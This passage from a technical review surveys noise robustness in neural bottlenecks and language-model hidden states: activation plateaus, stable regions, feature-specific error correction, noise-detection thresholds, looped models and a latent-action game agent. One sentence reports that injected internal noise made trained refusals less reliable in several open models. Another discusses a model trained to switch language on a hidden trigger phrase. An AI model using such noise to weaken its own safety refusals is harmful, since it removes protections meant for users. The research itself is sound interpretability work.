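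They then trained ten networks with two coordinates and ten with eight, and used probes to read the angle from each. These are the errors for one simple probe:

| Coordinates in z | Best run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.62° | 15.8° | 14.8° |
| 8 | 0.17° | 0.20° | 0.03° |

Two coordinates can hold the angle accurately, since a more flexible probe recovered it to within 0.28° in the best run. But the probe's average error over the ten runs was 13.5°, so some runs must have learned poor codes. With eight coordinates, nearly every run succeeded. The extra coordinates did not store additional variables, because two estimates put the dimensionality of the eight-coordinate codes at about two. The KL penalty was weak in both cases, so stronger noise cannot explain the improvement.

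This makes the experiments that retrain a network at each width harder to interpret. When Todorov and Sabatelli's agents failed at a small k, the bottleneck may have been too narrow for the task, or only too narrow for training to succeed reliably. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by training a wider bottleneck and then measuring how many dimensions the codes occupy.

### Which disturbances noise training covers

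Training with noise protects best against noise of the same kind and size, added at the same place. Alemi and colleagues found that, for well-chosen values of β, a single noisy sample classified digits about as well as an average over twelve samples, so fresh noise rarely changed the answer. This protection can disappear quickly when the noise grows or becomes correlated across coordinates.

Deliberately shifting the code has the same limit. In the simulated task, Yu and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the shifts were larger and the final success rate fell to 74%. The resulting codes were unlike any in the frozen policy's training, and the movements it generated no longer suited the situation.

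Adding noise to z during training only indirectly trains the encoder to remove noise that enters before the bottleneck. Adding noise to the input or to earlier layers trains the encoder to do this directly, because the penalty that Camuto and colleagues derived then includes the encoder's sensitivity.

Irrelevant changes in the scene are even harder to handle, because they are neither small nor random. Yu and colleagues tested their trained robots ten times in each of ten altered situations, and the robots succeeded in 69% of attempts. They handled a plastic orange every time, but succeeded in only half the attempts with a real fried egg, which was softer than the model used in training, and in 40% when distracting objects lay around the banknotes. Without the same tests on a policy that has no bottleneck, these results don't show whether compression helped. Yu and colleagues describe VIB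 as a regulariser that does not guarantee the policy will ignore such changes.

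## Adding noise to the hidden states of language models

Fornasiere and colleagues tested eight language models, none of which had been trained with dropout or with Gaussian noise in the hidden states, according to the models' technical manuals. All eight still answered easy questions correctly with moderate noise in every layer. They tolerate this noise partly because most random noise misses the directions on which a decision depends. Trained language models also respond nonlinearly, so a disturbance has little effect until it reaches a certain size, when the effect suddenly jumps.

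### Setting up a noise experiment

The experimenter runs a prompt through the model, changes the hidden state at an intermediate layer, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run.

Many studies change only the last token's residual stream, at one early layer. The earlier tokens' vectors stay clean, so attention heads in later layers can still bring in undisturbed information from them. Fornasiere and colleagues instead add noise to every token of a sentence in every layer, at the outputs of both the attention heads and the feedforward network. In a 32-layer model such as Llama3.1-8B, each token's stream then receives 64 separate draws of noise, each with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If later layers did not respond to the noise, it would build up to a standard deviation of 8σ.

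The size of the disturbance can be a fixed σ, a fraction of the state's length, or an angle. Because random noise is almost perpendicular to a wide state, noise of relative amplitude α turns the state by an angle θ with tan θ = α, and also makes it longer. At α = 1, the state turns by 45° and becomes 41% longer. The extra length has an effect of its own, because later layers add their outputs to the stream, and the same output turns a longer vector less. To study the turn alone, the experimenter can rotate the state without changing its length:

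h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · u,

where u is a direction of length one perpendicular to h.

We can measure the effect of the noise by the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states at a late layer, the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, or accuracy on a task. The choice affects what a plateau looks like. If the network responded linearly, the distance would grow in proportion to a small disturbance, but the KL divergence would grow with the square of the disturbance. A KL curve therefore starts out flat in any smooth network, with or without a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) uses distance for its main results because KL plots tended to hide the shape of the plateaus.

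### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

The term "activation plateau" comes from Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's state, just before the second layer, towards random targets. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Perpendicular noise would have to be almost as long as the state (α = 0.84) to turn it that far.

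They also started from artificial states drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real states. The KL divergence rose immediately as they moved away from these artificial states. This comparison is better evidence for plateaus than the flat curve alone, because KL curves start flat even without a plateau.

The random targets also had the covariance of real states. Isotropic directions affected the output much less, probably because later layers respond mainly to the directions along which real states vary. A model can therefore tolerate isotropic noise better than more realistic disturbances.

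Heimersheim and Mendel also found that the plateau ended sooner when they moved a state towards another real state than when they moved it towards a random target. Giglemiani and colleagues measured this difference using 1,000 disturbances of each kind, in states with a typical length of 56. The response rose most steeply after a displacement of 20.6 towards real targets and 26.2 towards random ones. Heimersheim later lost some confidence in the original result because follow-up work suggested that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the gap. Giglemiani and colleagues used the same kind of baseline, so the same doubt applies to their figures.

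Their other experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They built artificial states by replacing each active direction with another that is active about equally often. The plateaus around these states were less pronounced than those around real ones. When they also matched the angles between the directions, the artificial states became more realistic, but their plateaus were still less pronounced than the real ones. So a plausible collection of features is not enough to produce a full plateau, at least with features from this autoencoder.

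### Stable regions and their boundaries

If every real state has a plateau, a path from one real state to another should cross a boundary somewhere. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such boundaries in the OLMo and Qwen2 models, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's states A and B from two prompts, after the first layer, and replaced A with

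A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. At each step, they measured how far the final state had moved from its original position, as a share of the distance at t = 1.

One pair of prompts described a house at the end of a street and ended in "was very" or "was in". The model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a", respectively. The final state hardly moved at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly moved again. The difference between the two words' logits changed similarly, so the jump corresponded to a change in the prediction. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and similar ones probably share a region.

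The second conclusion is weaker, because networks with random weights, which have no such regions, also produced nearly straight lines. A straight line suggests a shared region only if the total movement is small, and dividing by the distance at t = 1 removes the size of that movement. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions, even for similar prompts.

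Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training, and this increase levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. The model might be forming more regions, or the boundaries between existing regions might be getting sharper. To find out which, they coloured two-dimensional slices through three real states according to the model's output. Early in training, the colours blended smoothly. Later slices had areas of solid colour with increasingly sharp edges, and in a few slices one area seemed to split into two.

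As the boundaries between regions sharpen during training, noise that leaves a state inside its region has less effect, but noise that pushes it across a boundary has its full effect within a shorter distance. A state close to a boundary can therefore become more fragile.

These regions are much larger than the pieces on which a network computes a single linear function. Janiak and colleagues usually found one jump in the output between two dissimilar prompts, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's feedforward network changed sign. Most of these sign changes therefore have little effect on the output by themselves.

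Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. The exception may not apply to every version of Gemma, since *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

### Basins around real states in larger models

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied circles of hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Each circle was centred at the origin and passed through a real state, so all its points had the same length. They ran the points through one or more layers and measured how far the output moved for each small step around the circle. The output moved slowly near the real state and fastest about 90° away from it.

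Artificial states with the mean and covariance of real ones also lay in slow zones. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 experiment, where only real states had plateaus. The two experiments used different models, layers and measures of change, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

In the larger models, real and artificial states differed more clearly in the space between two states. A circle through two real states had a fast stretch between them, a barrier that pushes their surroundings apart, while two artificial states usually shared one slow zone. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

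Changes in length gave another sign. When a layer adds an output u to a state h, the new squared length is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖².

If a layer's output pointed in a random direction, it would be almost perpendicular to the state, and adding it would make the state longer. Real states did grow moderately, but artificial states shrank in many layers, which is possible only if the layer's output points partly against the state. After more layers, the growth of artificial states approached that of real states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the layers gradually correcting artificial states by moving them into the region where real ones lie.

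The growth rate is indirect evidence for such a move. Even a complete return to that region might not restore the original information, because the disturbed state could end up in the basin of a different real state. The model would then continue fluently with the wrong content.

Clean copies in other tokens cannot fully explain the pattern, because the growth around real states appeared even when Finlayson and colleagues removed all the surrounding text except the start-of-sequence token. They attribute the correction mainly to the feedforward networks.

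### Why superposition needs selective correction

Theories of superposition predict a particular kind of correction. Suppose a state with 4,096 dimensions represents 20,000 features, each along a random direction of length one, and 100 of them are active with strength 1. A readout of an inactive feature should give 0, but each active feature adds a small error, and the total error has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16.

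The readings for the 19,900 inactive features are each small, but their squares add up to about 486, compared with 100 for the active features. A layer that passed every reading on unchanged would therefore pass on much more interference than signal. Setting all readings below 0.5 to zero would keep nearly every active feature and let through only about 14 false ones.

The same threshold protects against random noise. Noise ten times as long as a single feature changes each reading by only about 10/√4,096 = 0.16, while a push of length 1 along a feature's own direction changes that feature's reading by 1. The network should therefore have a wide plateau in random directions and a narrower one along its features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

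### Measuring the shape of a plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared pairs of directions with mixtures of each pair, because a direction can be sensitive without being a feature, so finding sensitive directions is not enough to test the theory. If correction is selective, a mixture should need a larger disturbance than either pure direction, because it is only partly aligned with each.

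They rotated the last token's state after an early layer (layer 2) without changing its length, and measured the distance it caused at the second-to-last layer. Each measurement was the median over 30 short web texts. For a pair of directions, they set a threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that takes the response above this threshold. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures

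cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂,

with φ running from 0° (purely d₁) to 90° (purely d₂). Before mixing, they made the two directions perpendicular to each other and to the state.

Their model assumes that the response depends on a disturbance v only through

Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ,

where the fᵢ are the special directions, the weights wᵢ are their sensitivities, and p is an exponent to fit. A rotation by θ moves the state a distance of ‖h‖ sin θ along the mixture, which is ‖h‖ sin θ cos φ along d₁ and ‖h‖ sin θ sin φ along d₂. At the plateau's edge, the sum has the same value for every mixture. If the pure directions break the plateau at θ₁ and θ₂, these two angles fix the weights, and the edge satisfies

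(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1.

This curve is a superellipse. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and as p increases it bulges outwards towards a rectangle.

Under the equation, an equal mixture of two directions that each break the plateau at 30° also breaks it at 30° when p = 2. The angle rises to 32° when p = 2.42 and 34° when p = 3, and it approaches 45° as p grows without limit. At that limit, each direction has its own threshold, and the response begins only when the disturbance crosses one of these thresholds.

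An exponent of p = 2 cannot provide the selectivity that the theory requires. Suppose two perpendicular features have weights of 4 and 1. A disturbance of length one that mixes them equally gives a response of 2.5, more than the 1 from the weaker feature alone. In general, a response with p = 2 can have at most one direction that is more sensitive than all its neighbours, however many features the state represents. With p above 2, each of several perpendicular features can be more sensitive than the directions close to it.

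### What the exponent was for different directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of directions that might be features. The first were contrastive directions, which are average differences in hidden states between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for concepts such as gender and wealth, for natural languages and for programming languages. The second kind came from a sparse autoencoder, and the third from MELBO, which searches for the directions with the largest effect on later layers.

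As controls, they used random directions, principal components and average differences between unrelated prompts. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Unrelated differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
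| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The unrelated differences are the most informative control because they come from real states, as the contrastive directions do, and differ from them only in lacking a shared concept. So the gap between 2.42 and 2.05 is hard to attribute to the covariance of the states. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, because its interval overlaps with those of all three controls.

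The contrastive result held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families. It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text or the measure of the response, and when they added the disturbance instead of rotating the state. Across these variations, the mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually turned 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

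The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent p of 2.42, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a displacement only 6% longer than a pure direction does. The true exponent may be larger if contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim examined this in a small artificial network that removes noise from patterns and represents 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. They found that p was between 3 and 3.4 along the network's exact features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features. Because the network has two layers and an unusual activation function, these results are better evidence for the method than for any particular value of p in language models.

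### What else could explain the exponent

A linear network also produces an ellipse, because the squared length of a linear response is quadratic in the disturbance. An exponent above 2 would then indicate that the network responds nonlinearly at the angles where the plateau ends.

Even in a linear network, a mixture of two directions would also need a larger rotation if their effects partly cancel at the later layer. For an equal mixture of equally sensitive directions, an average cosine of −0.11 between the two effects would be enough to produce p = 2.42. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim combined each pair only with positive weights. Repeating the test with the sign of one direction reversed would distinguish cancellation from selective correction, because effects that had cancelled would now reinforce each other, while selective correction would still give p above 2.

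They also discuss two other possible explanations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that the model learned in training, perhaps through broad basins of attraction, and have nothing to do with interference between features. Or the model might correct errors without using fixed feature directions. If real states lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, later layers could push a disturbed state back towards that surface. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues found fit both explanations as well as they fit selective correction. Contrastive directions still differ from controls under either explanation, but the difference has to be interpreted differently.

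A direction with a high exponent p is not necessarily a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### How much noise a model tolerates on a task

Fornasiere and colleagues measured how much noise it takes for a model to start giving wrong answers, which cannot be inferred from a plateau in the distance between states. They added noise to one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence was about a given topic, such as animals. Their upper limit, σ_max, is the last noise level they tested before accuracy fell below 95%.

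They also gave the models two sentences, added noise to the hidden states of one, and asked which it was. The lower limit, σ_min, is the highest noise level at which the models still answered at chance, before they began to identify the noisy sentence.

| Model | σ_min | σ_max | σ_max / σ_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 | 3.3 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 | 2.3 |
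| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.9 |

Every model began to locate the noise before its comprehension failed. The upper limit applies to a very easy task, though, because several words in a sentence usually indicate its topic and each token receives its own noise, so the model can combine many partly independent clues. Comprehension could fail at a much lower σ on a question that depends on a single word.

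### Why σ cannot rank the models

The upper limits in the table depend on the scale of each model's residual stream, so they don't show that Qwen3-32B is 22 times as robust as Llama3.1-8B. Multiplying Llama3.1-8B's embeddings, and everything its layers add to the residual stream, by 27 would make the stream's values 27 times as large. The model would still give the same answers, because each layer normalises the stream before using it. Noise with a given σ would then be 27 times smaller relative to the values it disturbs, so the upper limit would rise from 0.010 to 0.27, the same as that of Seed-OSS-36B.

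The ratio of the two limits does not depend on the size of a model's activations. It varies only from 1.9 to 4.4, which is further evidence that much of the 67-fold gap between the upper limits comes from differences in activation size. The ratio does not measure robustness either, because a model can have a high ratio just by locating weak noise well.

To compare models fairly, an experimenter would need to report the size of the noise relative to the activations at each point where it enters, and the number of those points. The result would still depend on the task and its margins.

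### How models detect noise

Between the two limits, the models scored 95% or more on the comprehension task, where the noisy sentence was the correct answer half the time. They would have scored about 50% if the noise had simply made them choose the noisy sentence whatever the question, so this bias does not explain how they located the noise in that range.

Another possible explanation is that models locate the noise because it lowers the probability they give to a sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability that a model gave to a sentence with and without noise. When the noisy sentence came second, after a clean copy of itself, most models gave it a higher probability than they did without noise, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. How models locate the noise is still unknown.

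The models did worse when judging a single sentence. Without noise, no model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6% of trials. At σ_max, most models reported one in at least 95.9% of trials, but Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did so less often. The models rarely answered "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so the noise did not simply make them say "yes".

Some models could also distinguish Gaussian noise from dropout. Given the choice between "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly chose "jitter" in up to 86.7% of trials with Gaussian noise. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B rose as both the noise and the dropout got stronger, and none of 50 unrelated pairs of labels produced the same pattern. Most of the other models learned the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt, although Llama3.1-8B stayed near chance.

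Fornasiere and colleagues tracked the ability to locate noise through the training of Olmo3.1-32B. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of the first stage of pretraining and rose only in its last checkpoints, although the model could answer the comprehension questions well before then. The model performed above chance by the end of pretraining, so the ability does not depend on later training to follow instructions.

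These results show that error correction can protect one decision without removing the noise from the hidden state. The model located the noise slightly more easily when it was added to only the first third of the layers than when it was added to all of them. The remaining layers therefore left enough trace of the noise for the model to report it, even at levels that did not impair comprehension.

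Shahani and Scheutz (2025) found that internal noise made trained refusals less reliable in most of the older open models they tested, though not in Qwen2.5 (*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*). In the one reasoning model they examined, the overall structure of step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact.

### When Gaussian noise is a poor baseline

Researchers also use noise to find out which parts of a model carry a piece of information. They corrupt the input with noise, restore one internal state from the uncorrupted run, and see how much of the original output returns:

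recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted).

The method assumes that the noise removes the information of interest and leaves the rest of the model working normally.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, checked this assumption in Gaperon-8B, which its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a specific nine-token Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues measured how much higher the logits of French words were than those of English words. When they replaced the embeddings of the phrase with Gaussian noise, the model produced degenerate text, including repeated characters and fragments of code, in 6 of 10 test cases. They then replaced the phrase with common English words, which leaves a normal input.

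At layer 3, restoring the last token's state recovered 1% of the effect with Gaussian noise and 47% with neutral words. Part of this gap comes from the baseline in the formula. The median difference between French and English logits was about 5.5 with the phrase intact, −0.9 with Gaussian noise and −2.4 with neutral words. If the restored run had ended at the same value in both cases, the lower baseline alone would have raised recovery from 1% to about 20%.

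Kulumba and colleagues attribute the rest to attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which still have to attend to the other tokens of the phrase. Gaussian noise had damaged those tokens so badly that the heads could not use the restored state. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

The reverse test had a similar problem. Kulumba and colleagues kept the phrase intact and replaced only the last token's state with its corrupted version. When they used neutral words for the corruption, this removed about 95% of the switch to French. When they used Gaussian noise, it removed more than 100%, because the damaged state pushed the output even further from French than corrupting the whole phrase did. Their main conclusions about where the signal travels were the same with both methods, but they recommend checking any corruption baseline against an alternative.

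### When measures of robustness disagree

*How Perturbations Propagate* compares several measures on the same disturbances. The disturbances change the input text rather than the hidden states, but noise studies also use these measures. Which disturbance did more harm depended on the measure. Replacing half of all characters changed GPT-2's generated text more than replacing half of all tokens did, with average difference scores from the original of 0.93 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But replacing tokens raised the average surprisal of the input text more, to 10.2, compared with 6.7 for replaced characters and 3.9 for clean text.

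The two measures can move in opposite directions for the same kind of disturbance. When the share of replaced characters rose from 30% to 50%, the generated text moved further from the original, but the surprise fell from 7.2 to 6.7. An internal measure, the estimated number of dimensions that the hidden states occupy, added another disagreement. In the early layers, heavy character replacement lowered this number, whereas token replacement raised it the most. *How Perturbations Propagate* concludes that a claim of robustness based on a single measure can mislead.

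The same can happen with noise in a hidden state. Much of the resulting movement at a late layer may lie in directions that the readout ignores, so a model whose late-layer state moves farther than another's can still be more accurate.

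## When the noisy state is the only copy of the input

When an experimenter disturbs only the last token's state in an ordinary transformer, later layers can still use the clean states of earlier tokens. Some networks keep no other copy of the input. Suppose the robot takes one picture at the start of the corridor and then updates its two numbers at every step from their previous values. If noise corrupts the numbers, the robot has no other information to correct them with, as it would if it took a new picture at every step.

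### Carry loops and re-read loops

The same contrast exists among looped language models, which send their state through one block of layers several times before producing each token. This adds computation without adding weights. Olszowiec and colleagues distinguish two designs. In a carry loop, the embedded prompt is the starting state, and each pass computes

h_{t+1} = f(h_t).

After the model reads the prompt into its hidden state, that state holds the only copy. By the data processing inequality, no later pass can recover information about the prompt that noise has removed from the state.

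A re-read loop starts from a random state s₀ and receives the embedded prompt e again at every pass:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, e).

A one-number example shows why re-reading the input can help. Suppose the re-read loop computes s_{t+1} = ½s_t + ½e, which settles at s = e. Each pass halves the error in the state, so 1/256 of the starting error remains after eight passes. Noise 50 times as large as e shrinks to about a fifth of e. A carry loop that computes h_{t+1} = ½h_t halves the signal along with the noise, so their ratio never improves.

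### How the two designs responded to noise

Olszowiec and colleagues tested five models with carry loops (four versions of Ouro, and LoopUS) and three with re-read loops (Parcae, Huginn and Rec-OLMo). They took 100 prompts from each of seven sets, including trivia, exam questions and creative requests. For each prompt, they generated one answer without noise and three at each noise level, always choosing the most probable token. They added the noise once, to the state where the loop starts. Its relative amplitude α ranged from 0.25 to 12 for the Ouro models and from 4 to 50 for the re-read models.

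Simple rules classified the answers. An answer counted as broken if, for example, more than half of its five-word sequences were repeats, and as on topic if it was fluent and contained enough of the prompt's content words. These are the shares of broken answers from the carry models:

| Carry model | No noise | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 2% | 3% | 76% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2% | 1% | 46% |
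| Ouro-2.6B | 3% | 4% | 88% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1% | 1% | 87% |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 1% | 12% | 89% |

The Ouro models tolerated noise with the same norm as the state, and LoopUS tolerated noise with half the norm of its state. At α = 4, almost no answers were on topic, even when the text was fluent. About half of the answers from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking were fluent but unrelated to the prompt. In one case, Ouro-2.6B responded to a request about social media with a Python function that checks for palindromes.

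At α = 4 and above, the average probability of the top token in the two standard Ouro models rose from about 0.8 to about 0.9, so a monitor that flags uncertain predictions would have missed the collapse.

The re-read models' answers changed much less, even at far higher noise levels. In the next table, similarity is the overlap in wording with the noise-free answer, from 0 to 1.

| Re-read model | On topic, no noise | On topic, α = 50 | Similarity, α = 4 | Similarity, α = 50 |
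|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcae-1.3B | 35% | 29% | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Huginn-3.5B | 63% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Rec-OLMo | 44% | 44% | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The main text gives the same similarity ranges, 0.53 to 0.78 at α = 4 and 0.39 to 0.77 at α = 50. The caption of the appendix table mistakenly gives the α = 4 range for α = 50. Parcae also declined slightly, with broken answers rising from 52% to 59%. Its starting rate was high, regardless of the noise, because Parcae, like Rec-OLMo, is a base model without instruction training and often repeats itself.

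Both tables of rates come from three sets made up mostly of harmful or provocative requests. At α = 4, similarity scores show the same split in all seven sets, with carry models scoring at most 0.04 and re-read models at least 0.46.

A low similarity score does not necessarily mean that the prompt was lost. At α = 0.25, the Ouro models produced the same first token with noise as without it for 92% to 98% of prompts. After 100 tokens, the two runs agreed on only 26% to 48% of tokens, because each changed token changes the context for all later tokens. At α = 1, Ouro-1.4B had a similarity of only 0.48 but stayed on topic slightly more often than without noise.

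### Which tokens received the noise

The paper's main text describes adding noise only to the last prompt position, but the formula in the appendix adds it to every prompt position and scales it to the length of all their vectors together.

The difference matters a great deal for a carry loop, because with noise on the last position only, the earlier tokens would still hold a clean copy of the prompt. The models' answers fit the appendix better. At α = 2, Ouro-1.4B turned a request about "stock prices" into one about "chip prices", and Ouro-2.6B replaced "accident" with "audit". Such errors are easier to explain if the noise disturbed the vectors of those words. Rerunning the experiment with noise on the last position alone would settle the question and measure how much the clean tokens help.

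### Whether the noise erased the prompt

A rough calculation suggests that the noise does not erase the prompt, at least at α = 4, although Olszowiec and colleagues call the collapse "prompt amnesia" and write that the noise erases the prompt from the only place that holds it.

The Ouro states have 2,048 coordinates per token. If an embedding has length L, noise with α = 4 has a standard deviation of 4L/√2,048 = 0.088L in any one direction. Two perpendicular embeddings of length L are 1.41L apart, so the noise has to push the state more than half that distance, 0.71L or about eight standard deviations, toward the wrong embedding before that one is nearer. Even with 50,000 other tokens, an observer who picked the nearest embedding would almost never make a mistake.

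Real embeddings are not all perpendicular, and those of similar words are easier to confuse. For two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the same noise moves the state closer to the wrong one in about 0.6% of cases. Most of a prompt should still be recoverable at α = 4. With 50,000 perpendicular embeddings, the nearest one would be wrong more than half the time only once α reached about 12.

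The collapse at α = 4 is therefore better explained by a failure to use information that is still in the state. Normalisation shrinks the signal to about a quarter at this amplitude, which may be part of the reason, and the Ouro models' training did not prepare them for such states. A carry model trained with such noise might learn to tolerate much more of it, since information loss itself becomes the limit only at a higher amplitude.

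### Why the comparison does not isolate re-reading

The experiment compares complete systems that differ in at least three relevant ways. First, the re-read models receive the prompt again at every pass. Second, their training starts from a random state and uses a random number of passes, so they learn to reach the answer from any starting point, while the Ouro models always trained with four passes from the embedded prompt. Third, the noise disturbed the prompt in a carry loop, but in a re-read loop it disturbed a random vector that held no information about the prompt.

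Because of this last difference, the test was much easier for the re-read models. Adding Gaussian noise to a random Gaussian starting state gives another random starting state with a larger norm. If the block normalises the state before combining it with the prompt, adding the noise amounts to changing the random seed. If it combines them first, the noise can overwhelm the prompt during the first pass, but the block receives the prompt again on the next pass.

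The noise-free runs all used one fixed seed, so they lack a useful baseline, the similarity between two noise-free answers from different seeds. Huginn's similarity stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 from α = 4 to α = 50, as one would expect if changing the starting state altered the wording but the size of the change didn't matter.

Measurements inside the loops are also inconclusive. Olszowiec and colleagues tracked the distance between noisy and noise-free states as a percentage of its value at the first measured pass. It fell to between 71% and 91% in Rec-OLMo but only to 97% or 98% in Parcae. In Ouro-2.6B at α = 4 to 12 it stayed between 96% and 102%, almost the same as in Parcae, although one model had collapsed and the other had not. The measure misses any correction during the first pass. It also averages over whole answers, and once two answers contain different words, their states should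 differ.

The eight models are also not eight independent cases, because four of the five carry models are versions of Ouro, and Huginn and Rec-OLMo belong to one family. Olszowiec and colleagues do give evidence against one alternative explanation, the number of passes. LoopUS was fragile even though it ran up to 20 passes and has a gate that smooths its state, while Parcae was robust with eight passes.

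### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An older study shows how to separate the effects of architecture and training. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained looped networks on small puzzles and ran them for more passes on larger ones. Earlier networks of this kind deteriorated when they ran for too long. Bansal and colleagues changed the architecture to supply the puzzle again at every pass, so that the network could replace distorted features. They also introduced a training routine that runs the loop for a random number of passes, treats the result as a new starting state, and trains the network to improve it within a random number of further passes.

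They tested each change's contribution and concluded that both mattered. Networks with both changes learned from 9 × 9 mazes and solved mazes of 59 × 59 and 201 × 201. These results are evidence about long runs rather than injected noise, but the same design would work for noise.

One would train four language models of the same size, on the same data and with the same number of passes, all starting from the embedded prompt:

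| | Clean training | Noise added to the state during training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt supplied once | A | B |
| Prompt supplied at every pass | C | D |

In all four models, the starting state has to contain the prompt. A carry loop cannot learn from a purely random start, because the prompt would then be nowhere in the network. Models B and D would receive noise of varying amplitude after a randomly chosen pass.

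The test would add the same relative amount of noise to the same positions in all four. If C tolerates much more noise than A, re-reading helps without special training. If B comes close to D, training explains most of the robustness. If only D is robust, re-reading helps only when the network has learned to rely on it. The test should also add noise at both early and late passes, because noise added just before the last pass leaves little time for correction.

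A further test in C and D would add the noise to the re-supplied embedding e and leave the state clean. If every pass receives the same noisy copy of e, the loop settles on the wrong prompt. In the one-number example, noise of standard deviation σ in e leaves an error of σ, however many passes follow. If the noise is drawn afresh at each pass, the loop averages over several copies and the error levels off at 0.58σ. Researchers could already try both versions on Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae without training anything.

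### Snapping to a known action

A network can also remove noise without a second copy of the input by moving each disturbed value to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a carry loop stores the side of the door as +1 or −1, and each of 16 passes adds noise with σ = 0.3. Without correction, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 1.2, and the final sign is wrong 20% of the time. If the loop resets the value to the nearer of +1 and −1 after every pass, the final error rate is 0.7%.

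Snapping also removes any indication that a value is uncertain. With σ = 1, the uncorrected value is wrong 40% of the time, but snapping raises this to almost exactly 50%, because the next pass starts from each wrong choice as if it were noise-free. Activation plateaus may act as a softer form of snapping, with the same weakness near their edges. Choosing a token has a similar effect in every language model. In Ouro, it removed most of the small disturbances at the start of answers, but each token that did change stayed in the text.

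Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, tested a game-playing agent that snaps in this way. CLAW learns from videos with no record of the player's commands. It compresses the change between two frames into a "latent action", a unit vector of 32 numbers. A separate network then learns to predict the right latent action from the current image. The agent finds the latent action closest to this prediction in a small set of labelled examples and issues the matching command. The 32 numbers are a designed bottleneck, since the command depends on nothing else.

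The task was to collect wood in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. At each step, Ayalew and colleagues mixed the predicted vector z with Gaussian noise ε before the lookup:

(1 − k)z + kε.

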